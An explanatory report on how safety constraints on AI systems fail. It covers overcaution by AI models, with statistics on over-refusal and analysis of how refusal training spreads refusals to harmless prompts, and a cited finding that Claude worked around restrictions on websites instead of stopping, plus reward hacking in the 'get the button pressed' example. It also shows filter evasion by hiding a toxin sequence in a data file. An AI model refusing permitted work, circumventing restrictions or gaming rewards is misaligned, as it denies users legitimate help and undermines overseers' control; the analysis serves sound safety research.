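Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that has to make people happy. When it plans to give them heroin, the programmers penalize that, and it plans to give them cocaine instead. When they penalize every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and after that is penalized, to advertise heroin. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of another option.

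The argument applies only if the system chooses actions for their consequences, the domain contains more similar options than the designers can list, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because one can forbid the center square and check that no other square has the same effect. A chess program doesn't meet the third and doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define a win completely.

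In the route example, a patch that forbids a safe route can increase the true cost. Suppose the routes are A, B and D with a budget of 0.1, and we add a route E with a reward of 5 and an unmarked true cost of 1. When A is correctly labeled, the policy ignores E because A has a higher reward, and the true cost is 0.1 per trip. If someone wrongly forbids A, the policy takes E on 90% of trips and B on the rest. The reward is then 5.7 and the specified cost is still 0.1, but the true cost is 1. E's missing cost label did no harm while A was allowed, but once A is forbidden it adds 0.9 to the true cost per trip, nine times the budget.

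Constrained reinforcement learning today maximizes a reward except in a few excluded cases. In a reply on Arbital, one commenter largely agrees with the argument but doubts that it will matter much in practice, because designs of this form look hopeless from the start and sensible people won't pursue them. That may hold for very advanced AI, though not for current systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

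A better approach is to have the system learn what the patches have in common. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, then a red one. After a few such patches, the robot should infer that it mustn't break any vases. One commenter notes that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that generalize, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another responds that this works only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the rewards may be "get the button pressed".

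### Learning the cost from accept/reject labels

Several methods apply this idea by learning the whole cost function from examples. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, argue that writing a cost function by hand is no easier than writing a reward function, which researchers already know to be hard. Judging a finished run is often easier. A passenger can tell that a drive was unsafe without assigning a number to every turn of the wheel. (Other methods infer the costs from the behavior of experts, which requires someone who can do the task well.)

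A label on a whole run doesn't identify the step that made it unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) asks people to label segments of a run and treats the result as a classification problem with noisy labels. If one step in a ten-step segment is unsafe, the other nine also count as unsafe at first. The classifier can correct this if steps like those nine also appear in segments that people labeled safe.

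*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses a model that gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors gives the predicted probability that a person would still accept the run. Steps common in accepted runs get factors near 1, while steps typical of rejected runs get much lower ones. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so a factor of 1 gives a cost of 0 and a factor of 0.5 gives a cost of about 0.69. If designers want people to accept 90% of runs, they set the budget to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. They don't have to supply a cost function or the threshold at which a run becomes unacceptable.

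The method was tested on 12 simulated tasks with labels from a hidden cost with a limit of 25. The trained policies' average cost stayed below 25 on every task. Four of the tasks were then repeated with 1,000 labeled runs each and some of the labels flipped at random.

| Task | Cost with correct labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
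| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise. That is fair for three of the four tasks, but in Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the policy exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels wrong. With 20% wrong, policies exceeded it in three tasks. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures mean little. Noisy labels can also make a policy less useful. With 20% wrong, the reward fell in every task, by more than a third in AntRun.

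Flipping labels at random is also a fairly mild test, because real labeling errors are seldom random. If labelers accept every run with a particular hazard, the model learns to treat that hazard as harmless, and training can steer the policy toward it. Wrong labels in a language model's safety data raise the same problem.

In a small test, a simulated two-legged runner had to stay upright for 150 steps. After a human had labeled 100 attempts per training run, policies trained with *TraCeS* stayed upright in 67% of evaluation runs, compared with 50% for the method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* and 33% for a simpler method. Each figure comes from only 30 evaluation runs.

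*TraCeS* helps with omissions because it keeps asking for labels on new runs as the policy changes. Each labeling error then has roughly the same weight in the error formula for the labelers' data as for the policy's behavior. If 1% of the current policy's trips are labeled wrongly, the omissions add at most about 0.01 to the true cost per trip, as long as the policy stays the same. In the route example, the labelers would see route C as soon as the policy began to favor it, although C made up only 1% of the old trips. They would still have to recognize the danger, and the policy would have to take C before anyone could reject it. Low and colleagues accept that unsafe runs will occur early in training and suggest collecting the first labels in simulation.

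## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations, and Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5 would pass most requests about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

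Earlier Anthropic models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, they could outperform specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

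Anthropic knew the filter was too broad and accepted this to release the model sooner. It later estimated that waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the rerouting on launch day, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. The filter looked more or less severe depending on what people counted. Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks on any subject in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw them on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible, because if 3% of sessions concern biology and the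 filter reroutes all of them, the overall rate is low but a biologist can't use the model for work.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export-control directive. Fable 5 was back in use by early August, when Anthropic replaced the biology classifier.

### What the August update changed

The new classifier let through far more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom, and allowed healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. By then, blocked biology requests went to a newer model, Opus 5.

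Anthropic has described the size of the change in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, says that the filter fires 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August wording is right and the test traffic stayed the same, Anthropic now lets Fable answer at least 85 of every 100 requests that were blocked at launch. Under the later wording, total fallbacks may have fallen by much less, because the figure excludes blocked requests from professional researchers.

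Neither figure measures how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it published no false-negative rate with the update.

Fable 5.1 still sends requests about life sciences research and development to Opus models. Anthropic and the US government set up a separate route for professionals, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The program was at first open only to some US organizations. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply to it for advanced biology capabilities, and Mythos 5.2 was available to vetted researchers. Fable 5.2 is again the same model as its Mythos counterpart, with stricter safeguards.

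Anthropic's test results partly show how much those safeguards reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much, since Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on the same benchmark when it tested Fable 5.1. For protein design, which is closer to the blocked subjects, Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

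### From a rule to a rerouted answer

The classifier starts as a *constitution*, Anthropic's term for a written set of rules separating content to block from content to allow. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it turned the new rules into training data, but its researchers described a general method in a 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*. In that method, a language model uses the rules to write example requests and answers, both ones to block and ones to allow, and a classifier is trained on these synthetic examples.

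Suppose a parent asks what to do for a child who has eaten yew berries. If the rules block toxicology with no exception for first aid, they forbid this question. That is a specification error, and the parent will get a fallback even if every later stage works correctly.

Suppose Anthropic adds an exception for first aid. The language model might write hundreds of permitted questions about swallowed bleach and none about plants, while many of its forbidden examples mention plant toxins. A classifier trained on these examples may well block the yew question. Judged by the rule, that would be a classifier error, even though the classifier learned its examples correctly. Testing it on more examples from the same language model probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the permitted questions would again leave out plants.

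Omissions can spread in the same way. If the rules list dangerous organisms but omit software for redesigning them, the synthetic data may contain no examples of forbidden requests about such software. The classifier might still block some of these requests because they resemble other forbidden ones.

A trained classifier typically produces a score, and its designers choose the score at which it fires. Lowering that threshold makes the filter block more without changing the rules, so a reader of the constitution can't tell exactly what will be blocked.

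Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, as well as the user's latest message. This makes it more likely that background text set off the filter when a disease modeler wrote "Hello."

After a fallback, the user sees a notice, and the rest of the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Programs that use the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get no substitute answer unless their developers have set up a fallback. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests even when the filter blocks them before any output, so users may pay for requests blocked by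 mistake.

Wrongful blocks are especially disruptive in long automated jobs. If each of 50 requests has an independent 1% chance of being wrongfully blocked, the job has about a 40% chance of at least one interruption. At 0.1% per request, the chance is about 5%. Real blocks probably cluster because the requests in one job share a subject, so some laboratories may hardly notice the filter while others can't finish their jobs.

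### Why most blocks are wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful and the classifier has a recall of 95%, so it blocks 95 of them and misses five. The other 999,900 requests are harmless. The *false-positive rate* is the share of these that it blocks.

| False-positive rate | Harmless queries blocked | Harmful queries blocked | Precision |
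|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

If π is the share of queries that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Recall has little effect on precision when so few queries are harmful. Raising recall from 95% to 100% in the first row would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The classifier would have to block fewer than one harmless query in 10,000 for half of its blocks to be correct.

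We can approximate the launch filter with the same numbers. Suppose 30,000 of the million queries are about biology, including all 100 harmful ones, and the filter blocks all 30,000. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 0.33%. An update then cuts the number of blocked queries by 85%, to 4,500. The new filter's precision is 2.2% if it still catches all 100 harmful queries, and 2.1% if it misses five.

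Anthropic could hardly tell these two outcomes apart by looking at what the filter blocks. Reviewers who read 100 blocked queries would find about 98 harmless ones in either case. To find the misses, they would have to read the 25,500 biology queries that the filter now allows and recognize the one in every 5,100 that is harmful. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's view that omissions are harder to notice than over-blocking.

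### The case for a safety margin

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. Its filter is meant to block the first two groups and, as a safety margin, part of the third. The August update made this margin smaller.

The main reason for a margin is that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. Producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that capable attackers know this and disguise their requests as ordinary research. Such attackers seem to exist. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, reported on misuse cases that the company had published.

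Anthropic also argues that the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the expected harm that blocking a harmful request prevents, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)c, which is the same as

p > c / (c + H).

In the example above, one biology query in 300 is harmful. If H is a million times c, the threshold is about one in a million, and blocking every biology query is justified even though 299 of every 300 are harmless. If H is only 100 times c, the threshold is about 1%, and blocking them all does more harm than good. Much of the disagreement about the filter is therefore about the ratio of H to c.

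Critics can argue that c is larger than it looks. A single fallback does little harm because Opus still answers, but people with legitimate reasons to ask about virology, including those developing treatments, run into the filter repeatedly. Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. OpenAI faces the same problem. In *Life science research special access program*, it concedes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers selected institutions fewer restrictions.

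They can also argue that H is smaller. H includes only the harm that blocking prevents, so it shrinks if an attacker could get similar help elsewhere or would fail in the laboratory anyway. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) points to other barriers, including DNA order screening and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. Anthropic replies that its tests show Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities that no other source provides.

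Outsiders have trouble checking that claim. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which assesses Anthropic's judgment about chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, objects that the judgment relies largely on subjective evidence. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside evaluation of these risks, though it had given third parties a near-final version of the model to review for several other risks.

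A wide margin was easier to defend at launch than as a permanent policy. Anthropic was uncertain about H, a fallback was a minor inconvenience for most users, and the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone. If the August classifier catches harmful requests about as well as the old one did, most of the original margin provided little protection, but no one outside Anthropic can check this without a false-negative rate.

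A margin also can't catch every disguised request. A robot's buffer relies on physical distance, but there is no equally dependable way to measure how close a request is to being dangerous. If someone puts a toxin's sequence in a file and asks for an ordinary purification protocol, the request may look benign and fall far outside any boundary drawn around dangerous wording.

Verified access deals with part of this problem by adding information about who is asking. Two people can send identical requests for different purposes, and no classifier that reads only the request can tell them apart. With the added information, Anthropic can use a smaller forbidden set for vetted scientists. But a single mistake in vetting could then let through many of one person's requests, and the cases Campbell reported involved scientists.

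### Too broad and too narrow at once

Wintermute and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake in July 2026. Fourteen experts wrote 107 biology tasks for AI agents, most of them with data files attached. The 61 *routine* tasks came from published research and often contained alarming words. The 46 *red-team* tasks were fictional and had a danger hidden in the data.

One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. One red-team task asks for help producing "the protein in the FASTA file" (FASTA is a standard format for sequences). The request sounds harmless, but the file contains a toxin's sequence. A filter triggered by the word "toxin" would block the first task and allow the second.

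The test covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI but not Fable 5. Each combination attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most on both kinds of task.

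A filter can be too broad and too narrow at once, blocking some harmless requests and missing some dangerous ones. Changing the threshold doesn't fix both errors. If the antivenom task gets a danger score of 0.8 and the hidden toxin gets 0.3, any threshold low enough to block the toxin also blocks the antivenom task. The scores have to change, which here means the filter has to examine the file.

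Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, before the model had a chance to reason about the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%. (Models also refuse harmless requests because of their own training, which is a different problem.)

Wintermute and colleagues then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked to do them. This small gain seems to have come with more refusals of routine tasks. In one setup, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of them when it acted as a judge. Because the filters blocked so many requests first, few decisions were left to compare, and Wintermute and colleagues call the result preliminary.

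These tasks show that the systems miss hazards hidden in data and block work that scientists have already published. They don't show that the systems refuse real researchers more often than real attackers. The experts chose routine tasks with suspicious wording and wrote red-team tasks without it, so a filter that relies on wording was bound to do badly. An attacker who openly asks for a weapon would probably be refused more often than these tasks suggest.

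Not every refusal of a routine task is a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues say that even an ideal agent might refuse some routine tasks, because published methods can be dual-use. An agent that refuses such a task is only applying a stricter standard than the journals that published the methods.

They also found that combinations that refused more routine tasks tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this as a sign that the wording triggers both kinds of refusal, but differences in strictness could produce the same correlation. If several companies used the same excellent classifier with different thresholds, the stricter ones would refuse more tasks of both kinds. Routine tasks were refused more often than red-team tasks, which is better evidence that the filters respond to wording.

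### Why a refusal rate misranks models

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Suppose a test has equal numbers of benign, borderline and dangerous prompts. A model that refuses 40% of each group has a refusal rate of 40%, and so does a model that refuses no benign prompts, 40% of the borderline ones and 80% of the dangerous ones. *Youden's J*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, distinguishes the two. Calculated on only the benign and dangerous prompts, J is 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. A model that refuses every prompt also has a J of 0, despite having the highest possible refusal rate.

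*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models in May 2026, shortly before Fable 5 appeared. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task stays the same within each set, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. Any difference in refusals within a set should therefore come from the target.

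Models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 distinguished the risk levels best, with a J (recall minus the false-positive rate) of 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so the drop must have come mainly from refusing more harmless prompts.

A test that records only "refused" or "answered" also can't distinguish partial help from full help. Nine of 18 leading models often gave some help with dual-use prompts, along with warnings. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even these.

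The refusals from Anthropic's models appeared to come from a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. Language models acting as judges assigned the same reason code to 99.8% of these refusals. When the researchers changed the background instructions on a smaller set of prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested.

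J also has a weakness, because it depends on which prompts the test's designers label as dangerous. *RefusalBench* assigns risk levels by fixed rules based on the target, such as whether the US government lists the organism as a controlled agent. One of its highest-risk prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which is very similar to the cobra-toxin task that Wintermute and colleagues class as routine. A model that refused both tasks would gain credit on *RefusalBench* but lose it on Wintermute and colleagues' test.

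That prompt also describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent". A filter that recognizes such words could get a high J here and still miss every toxin hidden in a file. A filter needs both to follow a stated risk classification, which *RefusalBench* tests, and to find a danger nobody has named, which *BioSecBench-Refusal* tests.

### When a wrong block leads to the police

When the filter on Fable 5 wrongly blocks a request, the user usually gets a somewhat weaker answer. After a similar mistake at Google, two fathers lost their accounts and police investigated them. Kashmir Hill reported their cases in the August 2022 New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*.

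In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software that looks for child sexual abuse flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. Mark lost his email, stored photos and phone number, which was also through Google.

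Google's report led the San Francisco police to obtain a warrant for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark to tell him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. A father in Houston had a similar experience after photographing his son for a pediatrician. The police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed.

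Google had people check what its software flagged, but they made the same mistake. A Google manager told Hill that the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in Mark's photos. The photos were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but the images didn't show that. This is a classifier error in this report's terms, since a photo taken for a doctor isn't abuse material, but better image recognition wouldn't have prevented it.

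The safety margin formula shows why such a system needs much stronger evidence than a biology filter. If H is a million times the burden of a fallback, a one-in-a-million chance of harm is enough to justify rerouting a question. If closing someone's account and involving the police is 10,000 times as burdensome as a fallback, the required probability rises to about 1% for the same H. A company can respond to weak evidence with something mild and reversible, such as asking for an explanation, and keep severe measures for cases that someone has examined in context.

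Both fathers noticed the mistake immediately and complained, as Saltzer and Schroeder would expect. But Google rejected their appeals, and losing their accounts made the mistake harder for them to correct. A person whose question Fable 5 reroutes can still use the service and report the error, and Anthropic says it uses such reports to narrow the filter.

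## Refusal training and its mislabeled examples

Refusal training makes the forbidden set F part of the model, unlike the biology filter on Fable 5, which is separate from it. Developers pair dangerous prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with ordinary answers, then train the model to reproduce those responses. They don't write an explicit rule defining F. The examples specify responses to a few thousand prompts, and how the model treats every other prompt depends on how it generalizes from them.

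This makes it hard to separate specification errors from classifier errors. When a model refuses a harmless prompt that wasn't among its examples, it has no rule to misapply, and the examples may all have been labeled correctly.

A small share of refusals in the training data can change a model's behavior a great deal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023), as cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026), reported that models responded safely to about 95% of dangerous prompts when about 5% of their training examples were refusals. Also in 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which made it easier to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. It includes 250 harmless, handwritten prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

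### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Lu and colleagues repeated the 2023 method on three small open models, using 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 dangerous prompts with refusals. After training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B responded safely to more than 90% of dangerous test prompts, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

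The explanation is that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Suppose a step trains the model to give response y to prompt x. The probability of the same response to another prompt x′ then changes roughly in proportion to a similarity measure,

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x),

where z stands for the model's raw output scores and ∇z for how much they would change if each parameter changed slightly. K is large when the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way.

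A toy model with four parameters illustrates this. Each parameter is the weight of one feature: whether the prompt is a question, contains the word "kill", mentions a person, or mentions software. The model adds up the weights of the features in a prompt and refuses if the total is above zero. K is then the number of features that two prompts share.

"How do I kill my neighbor?" has the first three features. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares two of them, and "What happens when a hurricane forms?" shares one. A training step that raises the neighbor prompt's score by 3 therefore raises the Python prompt's score by 2 and the hurricane prompt's by 1.

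Training on ordinary questions with ordinary answers corrects part of this by pushing the weight for "question" back down. But if "kill" and a person always appear together in the training examples, their weights always change by the same amount. Suppose both end at 4 and "question" ends at −3. The neighbor prompt scores 5 and the hurricane prompt −3, so the model correctly refuses the first and answers the second. But the Python prompt scores 1, so the model wrongly refuses it. This happens even though every label was correct, because no training example contained one feature without the other.

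Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, which have billions of parameters, when they estimated K for 25 dangerous prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between dangerous prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and barely changed during training. They considered only the first token of each response, because earlier work had found that it largely determines whether a model refuses.

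Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases. Even for the hurricane question, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. They had their models always pick the most likely next token, so a 10% chance of refusing would normally produce no refusal, but a small change in the wording could more easily make the model refuse.

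To fix this, they reduce the similarity before refusal training begins. They first trained each model to give 250 XSTest prompts and 500 dangerous prompts different internal representations, then did the refusal training as before. For comparison, they also added the XSTest prompts, with proper answers, to the ordinary refusal training. The table shows the results on OR-Bench, a set of look-alikes that neither method used in training.

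| Model and training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Dangerous prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training only | 34% | 95% |
| Same, with XSTest prompts added | 53% | 95% |
| Same, with separation first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training only | 59% | 93% |
| Same, with XSTest prompts added | 59% | 91% |
| Same, with separation first | 85% | 91% |

In the toy model, one or two answered examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would fix the problem. In these experiments, including 250 such examples among 21,000 others helped one model but not the other. Separating the groups first worked better but caused some loss of knowledge. Llama-3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, fell from 56% to 51%.

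Engineers can also try to repair a finished model without retraining it, for example by finding and removing a pattern in its internal activity that goes with refusing look-alikes. Lu and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5-7B's OR-Bench figure to 71% as well, but a language model acting as judge rated the repaired model's answers better than the original's only 36% of the time. On Llama-3-8B, the same repair increased false refusals.

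### The stock sentence and the reasons

A typical refusal in a training set opens with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes false refusals. They took 256 dangerous prompts with refusals and had a language model rewrite the refusals in several ways, changing as little else as possible, then trained models on each version mixed with 1,024 ordinary examples.

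The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look harmful, so higher numbers are better. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower numbers are better.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
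| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

Dropping the stock apology nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. The phrase "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet it lowered that share almost as much as the apology did. The problem seems to be that the responses to dangerous prompts all open in the same way.

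One plausible explanation follows from the toy model. If every response to a dangerous prompt opens the same way, the model can predict that opening from any cue those prompts share, such as a violent word. But it can't begin by explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal without identifying what the user asked for.

Kim and Kim tested the link to single words more directly. They trained five models on reasons alone, except that each model also saw the stock sentence whenever a prompt contained one particular word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). They gave each model 50 harmless prompts for each word. The model with the stock sentence on "shoot" prompts answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts, compared with 88% for a model trained on reasons alone. The other four words showed smaller effects in the same direction. For "money", only about 6 points of the drop from 60%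 to 36%, or three answers out of 50, are specific to the word, because the rate also fell to 42% in the four models where "money" had no stock sentence.

Removing the sentence raised compliance with MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%, although compliance with AdvBench didn't change and the average over four sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) was about the same. If p is the share of these prompts that are harmful, the change prevents 0.32(1 − p) false refusals per prompt and lets through 0.04p more harmful requests. By the earlier formula for safety margins, it is worthwhile if H, the harm from answering a harmful request, is less than 8(1 − p)/p times c, the harm from a false refusal. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, the limit is about 800 times c. The change would then be worthwhile for most everyday subjects but not for questions about biological weapons,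 where H could be a million times c.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, tried to supply the missing examples on a large scale. In their system, one language model writes prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, and another checks whether they are harmless. The system keeps a prompt only if at least one model from a separate pool refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. The training responses identify the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answer the safe one in detail and warn about the other.

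Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama-3-8B's rate of useful answers to harmless prompts from 57% to 99% on the dataset's own test. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, the rate rose from 45% to 65%. The OR-Bench result is more informative because the other test came from the same system as the training data. The model's responses to harmful prompts stayed at least as safe as before.

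The scoring also inflates the results of cautious models. Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer that avoids anything dangerous as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that gave every prompt a cautious partial answer could score 100% on both. This may partly explain another of their results. Llama-3-8B trained only on general reasoning examples responded safely to 17% of AdvBench prompts. Adding *FalseReject* examples with written-out reasoning raised this to 100%, even though the added prompts were all supposed to be harmless. The resulting model also scored 100% on harmless OR-Bench prompts. It had evidently learned caution from the added responses and applied it to harmful prompts, much as models trained to refuse harmful prompts can also refuse harmless ones.

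Human annotators checked the test prompts, but language models labeled the 15,000 training prompts. If a dangerous prompt were labeled harmless, training would teach the model to help with it. New examples meant to narrow an overly broad prohibition can therefore exempt requests that should stay forbidden.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

The false-refusal rates in *system cards*, the documents developers publish with new models, are far lower than those in these experiments. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.04% on harmless prompts about child safety, compared with 0.67% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context. The rates for Opus 4.6 on these two tests therefore differ by a factor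 of about 17.

Newer models sometimes refuse more harmless requests than older ones. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and most of these refusals involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. More recently, Anthropic described Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. But in tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones, as one would expect if refusals spread between similar prompts. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

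The prompts probably explain much of the gap between 0.04% and 20% or more. Researchers choose look-alikes because models get them wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had refused, and in 2025 leading models such as GPT-4.5 fully answered fewer than half of them. If one request in 1,000 is a look-alike and a model refuses 30% of them, those refusals affect only 0.03% of all requests. As with Fable 5's separate biology classifier, a low average does little to help the people most affected, who in this case are security researchers.

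### Preferred answers that aren't safe

So far the labels have been right and the trouble has come from how models generalize. When refusal training uses pairs of answers, the labels themselves can be the problem. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, minimizes

−log σ(βm), with m = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. Their probabilities are given by π for the model in training and by π₀ for the model before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as m grows, so training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Swapping the labels changes the sign of m, so training then makes the answer that should be rejected more likely relative to the one that should be preferred.

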